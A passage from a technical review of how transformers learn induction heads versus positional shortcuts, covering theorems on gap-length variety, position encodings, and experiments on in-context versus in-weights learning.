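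If we ignore neighbours, the leftmost place scores s(ℓ_min)/n and the midpoint scores s(1 + 1/n). When all gaps are equally common, the leftmost place scores higher than the midpoint once T is more than n + 1 times the shortest training length. If the shortest gap is 3, this requires sequences of more than 18 tokens with one trigger and more than 81 with eight.

Neither comparison is enough for the leftmost place to outscore the correct token, which scores at least S/n. That happens only if S is barely larger than s(ℓ_min) or something outside the leading terms interferes, such as noise from a small sample. The clearest case is a model trained on gap 3 alone and tested on a sequence of 10 tokens. No training sequence ended at position 10, so the shortcut has no link for it. The correct token scores S/n, as do positions 5 and 6, but the token at position 5 again counts twice, so the model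 outputs it. The shortcut in this model is thus a table of separate links, and when a link is missing, the model falls back on the position that most often held the answer in training.

### The max-sum ratio

Kawata and colleagues summarise the variety of the gap lengths in one number, the max-sum ratio:

R = (largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ) / (sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ over all gap lengths)

This is the largest value of s/S with T = 2ℓ + 3 replaced by ℓ. For gaps of 3 or more, T lies between 2ℓ and 3ℓ, so the replacement changes the ratio by a factor of at most 1.5. This doesn't affect a result about rates, but it can matter close to a threshold.

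| Training gaps, all equally common | Max-sum ratio R | Largest s/S, computed with T |
|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 3 to 8 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 10 to 15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The last three rows all have six gap lengths, but R is only half as large for gaps 10 to 15 as for gaps 1 to 6. Attention is initially even, so each position gets a larger share in a short sequence, and short sequences therefore contribute more to the gradient. Gap 1 contributes six times as much to the sum as gap 6, while gaps 10 to 15 contribute nearly equally and no single positional link stands out.

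Using longer gaps cannot bring R below 1/K, where K is the number of different gap lengths, because the largest of K shares is at least the average share. If every gap is 1,000 tokens long, for example, R is still 1. Since the correct token needs R to be below about 1/n, training needs at least about n different gap lengths, however long they are.

### What the theorems establish

Theorem 5 covers the ideal case in which each gradient step averages over the entire data distribution. Kawata and colleagues proved that, with suitable learning rates, there are two thresholds, ε₁ and ε₂:

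- If R < ε₁, the trained model passes the strict OOD test, which covers equal and unequal gaps.
- If R > ε₂, there are test sequences on which it fails.

Both thresholds shrink in proportion to 1/n as the number of triggers grows. If R lies between them, the theorem doesn't settle the outcome. The failure half of the theorem guarantees only that the model fails on some sequences, not that it fails on most. To prove it, Kawata and colleagues construct a sequence in which all the irrelevant tokens are the same, so that the model outputs that token when it attends to the wrong place.

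The proof leaves a wide range undecided. With s/S in place of R, its inequalities guarantee success when s/S is below about 0.8/(14n + 12), which is 0.03 for one trigger. With equally common gaps starting at 4, the longest would have to be about 1,800 tokens to reach that. The inequalities guarantee failure above 6.5/(n − 35), which only drops below 1 with 42 or more triggers. The lemma for the success half is printed with its inequality reversed, evidently by mistake. The proof therefore establishes how the required variety grows with the number of triggers, but for a concrete dataset, comparing the leading terms is a better guide than the proved constants.

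Theorem 6 extends the result to a finite training set. It needs separate samples for the two steps, and V below is the size of the vocabulary. Apart from constants and powers of log V, the required numbers of sequences are

- for the output matrix: (V⁵/n²) · (Σ√q(ℓ) / Σ q(ℓ)/ℓ)²
- for the attention matrix: (V³/n²) · (Σ√q(ℓ))²

For K equally common gaps, (Σ√q)² equals K, so the number of sequences needed grows in proportion to the number of different gaps. The output matrix also needs more sequences when the gaps are longer, roughly in proportion to the square of the gap length. This makes sense because the answer is harder to pick out from an even average over a longer sequence.

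These sample sizes are sufficient but probably much larger than necessary. For gaps 3 to 8, a vocabulary of 16 tokens and two triggers, the expression for the output matrix gives about 38 million sequences before constants and logarithms. Kawata and colleagues used 8,192 sequences in an experiment with those settings, and the induction entries still came to dominate. The experiment was also well outside the regime of the theorems, which assume that sequences are short relative to V/n². In the experiment, V/n² was 4 and the sequences had up to 19 tokens.

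### The cheapest training distribution

Longer sequences take more compute because attention compares every position with every earlier one, so the work grows roughly with the square of the length. Kawata and colleagues therefore asked which distribution of gaps has the lowest average ℓ² while keeping R at or below 1/n. Their answer, Proposition 8, is to use gaps from 1 to n, each with probability proportional to its length.

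For four triggers, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Every q(ℓ)/ℓ is then 0.1, so R is 0.1/0.4 = 1/4, and the mean squared gap is

0.1·1 + 0.2·4 + 0.3·9 + 0.4·16 = 10

The mean squared gap cannot be below 10 under this constraint. Let b(ℓ) be the share that gap ℓ contributes to the sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ. The constraint requires every b(ℓ) to be at most 1/4, and the mean squared gap is Σ b(ℓ)ℓ³ / Σ b(ℓ)ℓ. For this to be below 10, the sum of b(ℓ)·(ℓ³ − 10ℓ) would have to be negative. The values of ℓ³ − 10ℓ for gaps 1 to 5 are −9, −12, −3, 24 and 75, and they keep rising. The sum is smallest when b(ℓ) is 1/4 for each of the first four gaps, and it is then exactly zero.

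A uniform distribution over gaps 1 to K needs a much larger mean squared gap. Its ratio is 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K), which doesn't fall to 1/4 until K reaches 31, when the mean squared gap is 336. With eight triggers, the uniform distribution has to extend to gap 1,674, and its mean squared gap is about 935,000, compared with a minimum of 36 for the best distribution. The uniform range grows exponentially with the number of triggers because 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K grows only logarithmically with K.

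Starting the uniform range later makes the mean squared gap much smaller. With four triggers, gaps 4 to 10 are enough, and their mean squared gap is 53. Kawata and colleagues conclude that favouring longer contexts lowers the ratio much more efficiently than widening the range. Their distribution with the smallest mean squared gap favours the longer gaps within its range, but that range stops at n, so the result gives little support for using very long contexts.

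The cost measure leaves out the number of training sequences, and Kawata and colleagues note that including it could change the best distribution. In the four-trigger example, it would not make the uniform range of gaps, 1 to 31, the better choice, because the expression for the output matrix in Theorem 6 is about 78 times larger for that range than for the distribution that minimises the cost measure. Replacing ℓ with the full length T in the measure reduces the ratio between the two only from 34 to 18.

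More seriously, the theorems assume gaps of at least 4, and three of the example's four gaps are shorter. Replacing T with ℓ is inaccurate at such short gaps. Computed with T, s/S for gap 4 is 0.31, above the limit of 0.25, so the comparison of leading terms predicts that the shortcut wins on sequences of 11 tokens. Gaps 4 to 7 with probabilities proportional to their length satisfy the assumption and have a mean squared gap of 34, but s/S still reaches 0.26. Proposition 8 correctly solves the problem that Kawata and colleagues set, but the solution places the data exactly at the threshold, which is only approximate. Anyone designing real training data this way would want a margin, which in practice means a few more gap lengths than triggers.

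### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation covers only one gradient step for each matrix, whereas training on the task normally takes thousands. In later steps, sequences that the model already predicts well contribute little to the gradient. If the model learned short sequences first, long ones would then dominate the gradient, and the weighting by 1/ℓ would no longer describe how much each sequence contributes. Once the model fits all its training data, any remaining shortcut causes no errors on that data, so hardly any gradient is left to remove it. The first steps could therefore determine which mechanism the model ends up with, but the theorems do not show this.

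Starting from zero also helps the model generalise to new lengths. The entries of W for positions that never occurred in training stay at zero, so they don't interfere with the induction entries. In an ordinary model that learns an absolute vector for each position, the vectors for unused positions keep their random starting values and could disturb attention on longer texts.

The theory probably favours induction heads too much, because each vector already contains the preceding token. A model that has to build the whole circuit also needs a previous-token head, which forms last in the analysis by Muşat and colleagues. A positional shortcut needs no such head, so it could develop earlier, and overcoming it might take more variety than the ratio suggests.

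Kawata and colleagues also trained a three-layer model without the built-in preceding token, updating all its weights together. Greater variety again favoured correct copying, though the transition was less sharp. This is good evidence that the direction of the effect does not depend on the simplifications. The runs don't test the predicted 1/n threshold, because they all had one trigger. They also provide little evidence about long training, because Kawata and colleagues stopped each run once accuracy on the training distribution passed 90%.

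The induction head in this model is also narrower than the usual one. It consists of a separate entry for each trigger, so it works at new positions, which is all the theorems guarantee, but not for tokens that were never triggers in training.

Perhaps the model's most important simplification is how it represents position. Each position has its own entry, so the model cannot learn "attend halfway back" as one rule and has to learn each pair of positions separately, such as 9 to 5 and 11 to 6. That is why variety dilutes the shortcut. With a position encoding made of sine waves, a single setting of the weights could in principle express the halfway rule for all lengths. A wave of half the frequency turns through the same angle by position T as the original wave does by position T/2, so a head could match the two. Every training sequence would then strengthen the same positional rule, and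 varying the length might not weaken it at all. Kawata and colleagues leave other position encodings to future work.

### Whether long strings are better

In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) study when a transformer that fits random training strings will also be right on longer ones. They argue that a few long training strings can teach a model more than many short ones, which also seems to support training on longer contexts.

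Henry and colleagues study transformers with fixed numerical precision, so every number inside them takes one of finitely many values. Suppose one transformer defines the correct answers and another has learned to match them on the training strings. Henry and colleagues show that a simple machine can track whether the two agree as they read a string. The machine moves through stages without returning to an earlier one, and it advances at most C times, where C depends on the size and precision of the transformers and on the alphabet. If the two transformers agree on every string of up to C tokens, they agree on all strings. Checking only shorter strings might miss a disagreement that appears in a late stage.

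In a random string over an alphabet of A tokens, each new token advances the machine with probability at least 1/A until it reaches a stage that it cannot leave. For M training strings of length K, the error on longer strings is at most proportional to

1 / (M · P(K)), where P(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K tries, each with probability 1/A

When A = 2 and C = 10, strings of 10 tokens have P = 1/1,024 and strings of 20 tokens have P ≈ 0.59, so doubling the length cuts the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600. The total number of training tokens is proportional to K/P(K), which is 10,240 for strings of length 10, 34 for length 20, 28 for length 25 and 40 for length 40. Longer strings therefore sharply reduce the training tokens needed at first, but eventually increase them.

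Henry and colleagues tested this with ordinary gradient-based training. In one task, close to what an induction head does, the model had to mark every token that had followed the current token so far in the string. When the training strings were longer, the model needed far fewer of them to reach good accuracy on strings five times the training length. The experiments support the general shape of the trade-off, but the constants in the proved bounds are too large for the bounds to give practical numbers. Henry and colleagues kept only the runs that fitted the training data perfectly.

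This has little bearing on whether longer contexts discourage positional shortcuts. The main theorems cover transformers without position encodings, which cannot use a rule like "from position 9, attend to position 5". They also describe idealised learners rather than gradient descent; one of these learners draws weights at random until they fit the training data. In the induction task, the strings were random, so the repeated pairs appeared at many positions and distances. The long strings therefore also had the positional variety that the equal-gap sequences of Kawata and colleagues lack.

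Length helps for different reasons in the two results. In Henry and colleagues' result, a longer string reveals more of what the correct function does. In Kawata and colleagues' result, longer gaps even out the contributions of different gap lengths to the first gradient step, which helps only if the gap lengths vary. If a developer made every training sequence ten times as long but kept a single gap length, the max-sum ratio would still be 1, and the training data would contain no case where the halfway rule fails.

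Longer or larger training examples can be harmful in some tasks. Ye, Fu and colleagues study models that decide whether two points in a network are connected in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve the problem for networks of diameter up to 3^L, which is 9 for two layers. Training finds that solution if most of the training examples are within this limit, and a brittle heuristic if they are not. Copying after a trigger has no comparable limit on distance in Kawata and colleagues' model, so longer examples may not be harmful there. The connectivity result is still a reason to vary the gaps at moderate lengths before making the sequences longer.

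## Do models take positional shortcuts in other tasks and with other position encodings?

Transformers can also depend on position in tasks other than trigger copying. Translation models, ordinary language models and small transformers trained on arithmetic can all do worse when the same text starts at a different position, if they use absolute position encodings. Relative encodings largely remove that weakness, but they still let a model rely on a fixed distance between tokens. Varied training data doesn't always produce an induction head. In one task it leads the model to use the context to work out the right distance, and in another a wider range of examples favours a cruder rule.

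### More data without more variety

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning*, analysed an attention layer simple enough to solve mathematically. Each input has two tokens, and each token is a random vector of d numbers. The correct output is a mixture of the two tokens, with these weights:

target weights = (1 − ω) · softmax(x Q* Q*ᵀ xᵀ / d) + ω · A

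Here x contains the two token vectors, Q* is a hidden vector, and softmax is the exponential weighting that attention normally uses. The first part depends on what the tokens are, and the second is a fixed table, A, which in the main example gives each token a weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on the other. The number ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the target is positional.

The model sees the tokens with a position vector p added to each, and has to learn a single vector Q:

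model weights = softmax((x + p) Q Qᵀ (x + p)ᵀ / d)

Training has two main solutions. In one, Q lines up with the position vectors, and the attention weights depend partly on position. In the other, which Cui and colleagues call the semantic solution, Q lines up with Q*, and the attention weights depend almost entirely on the tokens.

Suppose attention depends on position alone, and the two tokens' products with Q, after scaling, are a and −a. Each token has a score of a² with itself and −a² with the other, so it puts 1/(1 + exp(−2a²)) of its attention on itself. With a ≈ 0.45 this is 0.6, which reproduces the fixed table A. No value of a can reproduce the part of the target that changes with the tokens.

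Which solution fits the training data better depends on α = n/d, the number of training examples divided by the length of the vectors. The positional solution has the lower training loss until α passes a threshold α_c, after which the semantic solution does. Cui and colleagues find this threshold by solving a set of equations numerically. The threshold rises with ω because the semantic part of the target becomes harder to detect. Their predictions agreed well with training runs at d = 1,000, where α = 1.5 means 1,500 examples. The derivation assumes, without a full proof, that a certain algorithm converges.

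A likely reason for the threshold is that the semantic solution requires the model to estimate all d entries of an unknown vector, Q*, while the positional solution mainly requires it to set one strength. With few examples, the model estimates Q* poorly.

This effect comes from the amount of data, not its diversity, since every example comes from the same distribution regardless of α. It also depends on the positional solution being wrong on that distribution. As long as ω is below 1, position alone cannot fit the target, and more examples make the error clearer. In the trigger-copying task of Kawata and colleagues, by contrast, the halfway rule makes no such errors in training.

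The threshold determines which solution has the lower loss, but training may not find that solution. Cui and colleagues reached each solution by starting gradient descent close to it. For the semantic solution, they started from the hidden vector Q* itself. From random starting points, training could end at either solution or get stuck somewhere else.

A second experiment in the same paper shows that positional attention is not always a brittle shortcut. The model had to count how often each letter occurred in a sequence of 15. In one solution, identical letters attended to each other. In the other, attention hardly depended on the letters, and a later feed-forward layer did the counting. Both solutions reached nearly 100% test accuracy.

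### Moving a sum along the line

Arithmetic written as text gives a clearer case of failure. *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (Yudin, 2026) trained small two-layer transformers to read a sum such as "12+34" one character at a time and give the answer modulo 97 (the remainder after division by 97). It used half of the 9,409 possible number pairs for training and half for testing. The models learned a separate vector for each absolute position.

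The baseline model trained on sums with no text in front, and it averaged 96.8% on new pairs written the same way. Yudin then put filler text in front so that the same kind of sum started later. A second model trained on sums that started anywhere from character 10 to character 70, with the range widening in three stages. A third also trained on varied wording ("templates") and had special markers around each sum. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. Guessing would give about 1%.

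| Training | Start at 0 | Start at 8 | Start at 16 | Start at 32 | Start at 64 | New templates, no markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Varied positions | 5.7 | 8.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 60.3 |
| Varied positions and templates, with markers | 5.0 | 22.3 | 96.7 | 97.0 | 99.3 | 80.5 |
| The same, with a relative encoding | 32.0 | 30.7 | 33.7 | 39.7 | 36.0 | 15.5 |

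Training with sums at varied positions made the model almost perfect inside the trained range, but it did very badly outside it. Accuracy was 8% at character 8, only two places before the start of the range. So the model learned to add only at the positions it was trained on. This is a weaker result than for trigger copying, where enough variety in the gaps can produce a rule that works at new positions.

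Barely trained position vectors, rather than a positional shortcut, may explain part of the failure. When a sum starts at character 8, its digits are at positions where no digit appeared in the baseline model's training, and the vectors for those positions may be barely trained. The model might then fail even if it had not learned to read from particular positions. Tests that keep every position within the trained range avoid this problem.

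The effects of position and template can be only partly separated. In the run with varied positions, the model was also trained on four versions of each sum at a time and penalised when its answers disagreed, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain. The new-template test also changes the sum's position, so the baseline's 1.2% could be due to the new positions as much as the new wording. The model with varied positions was trained without templates and still reached 60.3%, which suggests that position was a large part of the difficulty.

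Adding both templates and markers raised this to 80.5%, but no run included only one of them. They had little effect on the position test, where the average over all seven tested positions rose from 71.7% to 73.7%, almost entirely because of an improvement at character 8.

The relative encoding in the last row was a version of ALiBi, which lowers attention scores as the distance between tokens grows. This model largely failed to learn the task, with 21.4% accuracy on the ordinary test. Yudin suggests that learned absolute positions help a model group digits into numbers. But its accuracy was roughly the same at every position, and at the two untrained starting positions it was more accurate than every model trained on varied positions. The relative encoding seems to have removed the dependence on absolute position but also to have made the task harder to learn, at least with these training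 settings.

### Shifted positions in language models

Language models with absolute encodings have a similar problem, even at positions used in training. In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) gave models ordinary sentences but added a constant k to every position number. With k = 100, a sentence occupies positions 101, 102 and so on, with no text before it, and the distances between its words stay the same. The models had already processed text at these later positions, because developers usually pack several sentences into one long input during training.

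On a test of whether models prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, shifting the starting position clearly hurt BART, GPT-2 and OPT, but affected RoBERTa less. GPT-2 gave more than 70% of the sentences their highest probability with no shift (k = 0). On six other language tasks, the shift mostly lowered the accuracy of OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, although many individual prompts did best at a shifted position. Larger models were more sensitive to the starting position.

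Sinha and colleagues also fine-tuned models at one shift and tested them at another. Accuracy dropped, as it would if the models had tied the task to particular positions. But models trained and tested at the same non-zero shift also did worse than models with no shift, so overfitting during fine-tuning cannot be the only cause. The models may have been worse at handling text that started late. Results improved when the researchers put the usual start-of-text tokens before each sentence, which fits this explanation.

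They did not apply the test to relative encodings, because adding the same number to every position leaves all distances unchanged and should have no effect. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) checked this directly with shifts of 16 to 1,024 positions, within the trained context. Such shifts occur when a company runs a model for users, for example through padding or reuse of a stored prefix. In 32-bit arithmetic, these shifts changed only 40 of 948,000 answers from 21 models with rotary or ALiBi encodings. The shifts did change the answers of models with absolute encodings.

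In a control condition of the same experiment, the answers changed under all three encodings, and accuracy changed by up to 0.44 for a shift of 64. The rotary and ALiBi models therefore give the same answers only when the distances between tokens stay the same.

### Random shifts as a remedy

Developers can get much of the same protection without changing the encoding. *SHAPE* (Kiyono, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2021) picks a new random number k for each training sequence, normally between 0 and 500, and adds it to all of the sequence's absolute positions. A word that would have been at position 7 is now at 7 + k, so the model can no longer learn much about position 7 in particular. The distances between words stay the same.

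Kiyono and colleagues tested for positional shortcuts in English-to-German translation. They joined ten sentences into one input and compared the translation of the first sentence before and after moving it to the end. They used BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. The score fell from 28.81 to 20.74 for the model with ordinary absolute positions, but only from 28.51 to 27.06 for the model with randomly shifted positions. The inputs came from the training set, so the drop was due to the new order, not to unfamiliar sentences.

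In normal translation, the encodings scored almost the same. When only the test data contained sentences longer than 50 word pieces, ordinary absolute positions scored 29.22, random shifts 29.80 and a relative encoding 29.86. Random shifts also helped on the long joined inputs, especially with rare words. A rare word appears at only a few positions in the training data, and each new shift moves it to different ones.

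In Yudin's experiment, the filler text moved the sums in the same way, but only over part of the available range. A wider range might have fixed the failures at characters 0 and 8. The baseline model succeeded at character 0, so that position is not inherently difficult.

### Reading a fixed distance back

Models can still learn some positional shortcuts when trained with random shifts or relative encodings. With a relative encoding, a model cannot easily learn "read position 7", but it can learn "read 6 tokens back", which is always right if every gap in the trigger-copying task is 5.

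The distance from the final trigger back to the answer is always one more than the second gap, so the rule would still work if the training data varied only the first gap or added filler at the start. It fails only if the data vary the number of tokens between the two occurrences of the trigger.

A relative encoding may make varied gaps more effective at discouraging positional shortcuts. With equal gaps of 3 to 8, all equally common, any fixed distance is right in only one sequence out of six. In the model of Kawata and colleagues, the table of separate links depends on the final trigger's absolute position, which a relative encoding hides, at least initially. However, Cui and colleagues note that some transformers pick up position from the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to earlier ones, so a model could still recover the position and learn the halfway rule.

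Attending a fixed distance back is sometimes the right rule. In a task from *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026), the answer is always the token K places back. With K = 1, a rotary model's accuracy fell only from 1.00 to 0.83 as sequences grew from 12 to 48 tokens, beyond the trained lengths. The accuracy of a model with absolute positions fell from 1.00 within the trained lengths to about 0.07 outside them, close to the chance level of 0.05. The rotary model's attention still peaked exactly K places back in the longer sequences. In a copying task where the distance had changed, the same behaviour would give the wrong token.

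*Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) trains models to copy tokens after a delay, then tests them on delays that did not occur in training, within the same context length. Models with rotary encodings did worse than models with other encodings or with no explicit encoding. Unfamiliar positions cannot explain the failure, because every rotation angle in the tests had also occurred in training. This is fairly direct evidence that relative encodings do not solve the problem. However, the models were trained from scratch on artificial copying tasks, and the paper leaves tests on pretrained language models to future work.

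Pretrained models seem to rely less on positional shortcuts, though the evidence is more indirect. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) uses a number, ρ, that is low when a head's weights make little use of rotary position. Across four rotary language models with between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, heads with higher induction scores tended to have lower ρ, with rank correlations of −0.55 to −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads in each model were in the bottom 7–30% of heads by ρ.

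This also eases a concern about the prefix-matching score, which is that a head could score well by attending a fixed distance back when all the blocks have the same length. Such a head would presumably need to use rotary position heavily, so the strongest heads in these models are probably matching tokens. These models may differ from the small copying models because ordinary text repeats words at many different distances. But the two papers also differ in model size, training data and what they measured, so comparing them can't establish this explanation.

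A model that fails on longer or rearranged sequences may still have an induction head. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) includes an induction task that no purely positional rule can solve. Two-layer models that learned the task scored from 0.26 to 0.84 on longer sequences, depending on the position encoding. According to the paper, the scores varied because the circuit needs a working previous-token head, which absolute encodings support poorly.

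Changing the encoding can also turn an unreliable positional rule into a reliable one. When a model copies a string, the distance between each token and its copy is the same throughout the string, but it grows with the string's length. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) proposes a rotary encoding with two coordinates that keeps the relative position of source and copy the same at every length. With this encoding, models trained on strings of 1 to 100 symbols copied much longer strings better than models with other encodings did. Position is a more useful guide than content in this task because the strings contain only two different symbols, so matching a single token would find many possible sources.

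### Inferring the distance from the context

Training on several distances can also produce a mechanism that is neither a simple positional shortcut nor a standard induction head. In the task from *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025), each token depends on the token k places earlier, where k is called the lag. The transition probabilities are the same in all sequences, but each sequence has its own lag, drawn from a small set such as 1, 2 and 3. The model has to infer the lag.

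Suppose that A is normally followed by B, B by C and C by A, each with probability 0.8, and that the other possibilities have probability 0.1. The lag is either 1 or 2, and the sequence so far is

A C B A C B

With a lag of 1, the steps would be A to C, C to B and B to A, all unlikely. With a lag of 2, they are A to B, C to A, B to C and A to B, all likely. The model should therefore use the token two places before the next one, which is C, and predict A.

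D'Angelo and colleagues hand-built a three-layer transformer that does this. At each position, the first layer compares how well the possible lags explain the current token. In the example, this gives lag 2 a share of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89, and lag 1 the remaining 0.11. The second layer collects these shares from the whole sequence. The third layer attends to the token at the lag with the highest average, and the output matrix turns that token into a prediction.

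Transformers trained from scratch reached about the same accuracy as this construction. Their first and third layers had nearly the same attention patterns as the construction's, but their second layer collected the evidence slightly differently. Two-layer models couldn't solve the task with any number of heads the researchers tried.

The selective head copies by distance, like a positional shortcut, but it chooses the distance from evidence in the context. Unlike an ordinary induction head, it doesn't look for an earlier occurrence of the current token. A model could in principle solve the task more like an induction head, by matching several recent tokens and learning what tends to follow them. But with five different tokens and a longest lag of 3, there are 5⁴ = 625 combinations of three tokens and a follower, and the sequences had only 128 tokens, too few to estimate so many frequencies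 well.

Varied distances therefore favour a rule that can handle the variation. That rule does not always match by content, and in this task the answer depends on distance. The hand-built version would fail on a new lag because its first layer attends only to the lags in the training set. The trained models used absolute positions, so the result doesn't show how the mechanism would develop with a relative encoding.

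### When a wider range makes things worse

More variety can do harm when it adds examples that the model cannot solve by the general method. Ye and colleagues found this with transformers trained to tell whether points in a network are connected. They first trained two-layer models on random networks of 20 points. The models were almost perfect on new random networks, but when a network consisted of two separate chains of ten points, they almost never got the whole network right.

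The end points of the chains are nine steps apart, which is exactly the limit for two layers in the simplified model. The chains were therefore short enough for the transformer to represent the right method, but it had learned something else.

To explain this, Ye and colleagues split the simplified model's weights into two parts. The algorithmic part passes information only between neighbouring points, and each layer can triple the distance covered. The heuristic part ignores paths and predicts that two points are connected if both have many neighbours. This often works in random networks but fails on two unlinked clusters in which every point has many neighbours.

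The algorithmic part and the heuristic both grow early in training, since both help with easy examples. After that, which one prevails depends on the training data. Networks with unconnected points weaken the heuristic, because it predicts links that aren't there. Connected points that are too far apart for the algorithmic part to link strengthen the heuristic, because only it can reduce the error on them. The proofs assume non-negative weights and a particular symmetry, but the models that Ye and colleagues trained without those constraints behaved similarly.

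Narrowing the training data fixed the problem. The same standard two-layer transformer succeeded on the two chains when it was trained only on networks where no connected points were more than nine steps apart. In the simplified model, including a small proportion of networks beyond this limit in the training data did little harm.

Narrowing the data too far also caused failures. A simplified one-layer model can handle paths of up to three steps. When its training networks were limited to paths of up to two steps, it solved the smaller test chains but not the larger ones. With a limit of four, it struggled on both. A limit of three gave the best overall results. Choosing the range this way requires knowing how far the model's general method can reach, which is much harder to work out for a language model than for a model with one or two layers.

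## What does variety of tokens, classes and tasks change?

Variety of content mainly weakens a different shortcut, recalling answers from the model's weights. The more associations the training data contain, the longer the model takes to store them, so an induction head is more likely to form first. This variety doesn't make it harder for the model to read from a fixed position, though, and in the trigger-copying task, having more triggers even helps the positional shortcut.

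### Two ways to label an image

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on data that allowed both recall and copying. Each sequence contained eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then one more image whose label the model had to predict. The images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorize the labels.

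In "bursty" sequences, the final character also appeared three times among the first eight images, so the model could copy its label from the context instead. A second character also appeared three times, so choosing the most frequent label was not enough. In the other sequences, the characters were drawn at random and the context rarely helped.

Recall and copying give the same answer on a bursty sequence, so the researchers tested them separately. To test copying (in-context learning), they showed the model two characters that were not in the training data, four times each, and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random. To test recall (in-weights learning), they used familiar characters with their usual labels and made sure the final character did not appear earlier in the sequence. Guessing would score 50% on the first test, which counts only the two labels shown, and about 0.06% on the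 second.

A higher share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning. When 90% of sequences were bursty, increasing the number of character classes from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, as did increasing it to 12,800 by rotating and mirroring the images. Some characters look the same after a rotation, so in effect the model also saw single images with several labels. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many classes.

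Burstiness and a larger number of classes probably help for different reasons. Burstiness is repetition within a sequence, and without repetition the model has nothing to copy. A larger number of classes makes recall harder, partly because the model sees each class less often. But even at the same number of encounters per class, the model with 1,600 classes learned the labels much more slowly.

Two other changes made recall less useful, and both strengthened in-context learning. The first gave each character several possible labels, with the label fixed within a sequence but not across sequences. The second increased the variation among images within a class, from a single repeated image to all 20 drawings. The second result surprised Chan and colleagues, because varied images make the whole problem harder. The variation apparently hurt recall more than it hurt copying.

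In these experiments, models that were good at one kind of learning were poor at the other, except for some trained on skewed class frequencies. In a Zipfian distribution, the class with rank r has a probability proportional to 1/r^a, so a larger exponent a means more skew. With 12,800 classes and a = 1, the ten most common classes make up about 29% of the data, compared with 0.08% if all classes are equally common. At a = 1, the models learned the common classes in their weights and could still label new characters from the context, though they never memorised the rare classes. At a = 3, the three most common classes make up 97% of the data, and the models could no longer learn in context. Word frequencies in natural languages have an exponent close to 1.

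These results depended on the architecture as well as the data. Recurrent networks of the same size, which read a sequence one item at a time and have no attention, never performed above chance on the in-context test. The experiments measured only behaviour, so they don't show whether the transformers used induction heads.

### A race between recall and an induction head

In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, Gautam Reddy reproduced these effects in a network small enough to inspect. It has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a three-layer classifier. Its input is eight item-label pairs and then a target item to label. Each item is a vector of 63 numbers, made from the centre μ of its class and random noise η:

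x = (μ + εη) / √(1 + ε²)

The parameter ε sets how much the items in a class vary, and is normally 0.1. There are 32 labels and, in the main experiments, 1,024 classes, so many classes share a label. The matching item can be any of the eight context items, and the sequence starts at a random place among 65 positions. A positional rule therefore does little better than guessing when the context has only one matching item.

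As in the image task, more classes, more copies of the target's class in the context and more variation within classes promoted in-context learning and weakened recall. A Zipf exponent of 1 again produced both. Unlike in the image task, the network always ended up relying on its weights if even a small share of the sequences had no guaranteed match in the context, because copying could not bring the loss on those sequences to zero. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, in-context learning did emerge with 10% of such sequences, but it tended to decline later in training, which could reconcile the two findings.

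Reddy suggests that the network learns the two solutions independently and at different speeds. More classes and noisier items slow the learning of the classifier, while more copies in the context speed up in-context learning. If the network learns the in-context solution first, the loss falls close to zero, and almost no gradient remains for storing classes. With Zipfian data, the network has time to store the few common classes, while errors on the many rare ones continue to drive in-context learning.

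The in-context solution appears to be an induction head. When the network's accuracy on new classes jumped, each token began to attend to the one before it in the first layer, and the target began to attend to the correct label in the second. Reddy replaced both attention layers with an idealised induction head that has only two adjustable numbers, one for each layer. Combined with the classifier, it reproduced all the effects of the data, so competition between an induction head and a classifier is enough to explain them. This result and the attention patterns are good evidence that the full network works in the same way, although Reddy did not test this by removing the heads from the trained network.

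### Why the head appears suddenly

Before the jump, accuracy on new classes rises slowly while attention still looks unstructured. During this phase, the network learns to guess one of the eight labels in the context, which raises its accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Reddy explains both the slow phase and the jump with a formula for the loss. It has the same three quantities as the later analysis by Muşat and colleagues, so the same letters can be used: α for the previous-token head, β for matching and γ for the output. With N pairs in the context and L possible labels,

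loss = log(1 + (N − 1)·e^(−z) + (L − N)·e^(−z′))

z = γ·(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N),  z′ = γ·e^y/(e^y + 2N),  y = β·e^α/(e^α + N)

Here z is the lead of the correct label over the other labels in the context, and z′ is its lead over the absent labels. When α, β and γ are all zero, only γ has a nonzero gradient, with size (L − N)/(L(2N + 1)). For N = 8 and L = 32, this is about 0.044. As γ grows, the absent labels become less likely and the loss falls from log 32 ≈ 3.5 towards log 8 ≈ 2.1, the loss from guessing among the eight labels in the context.

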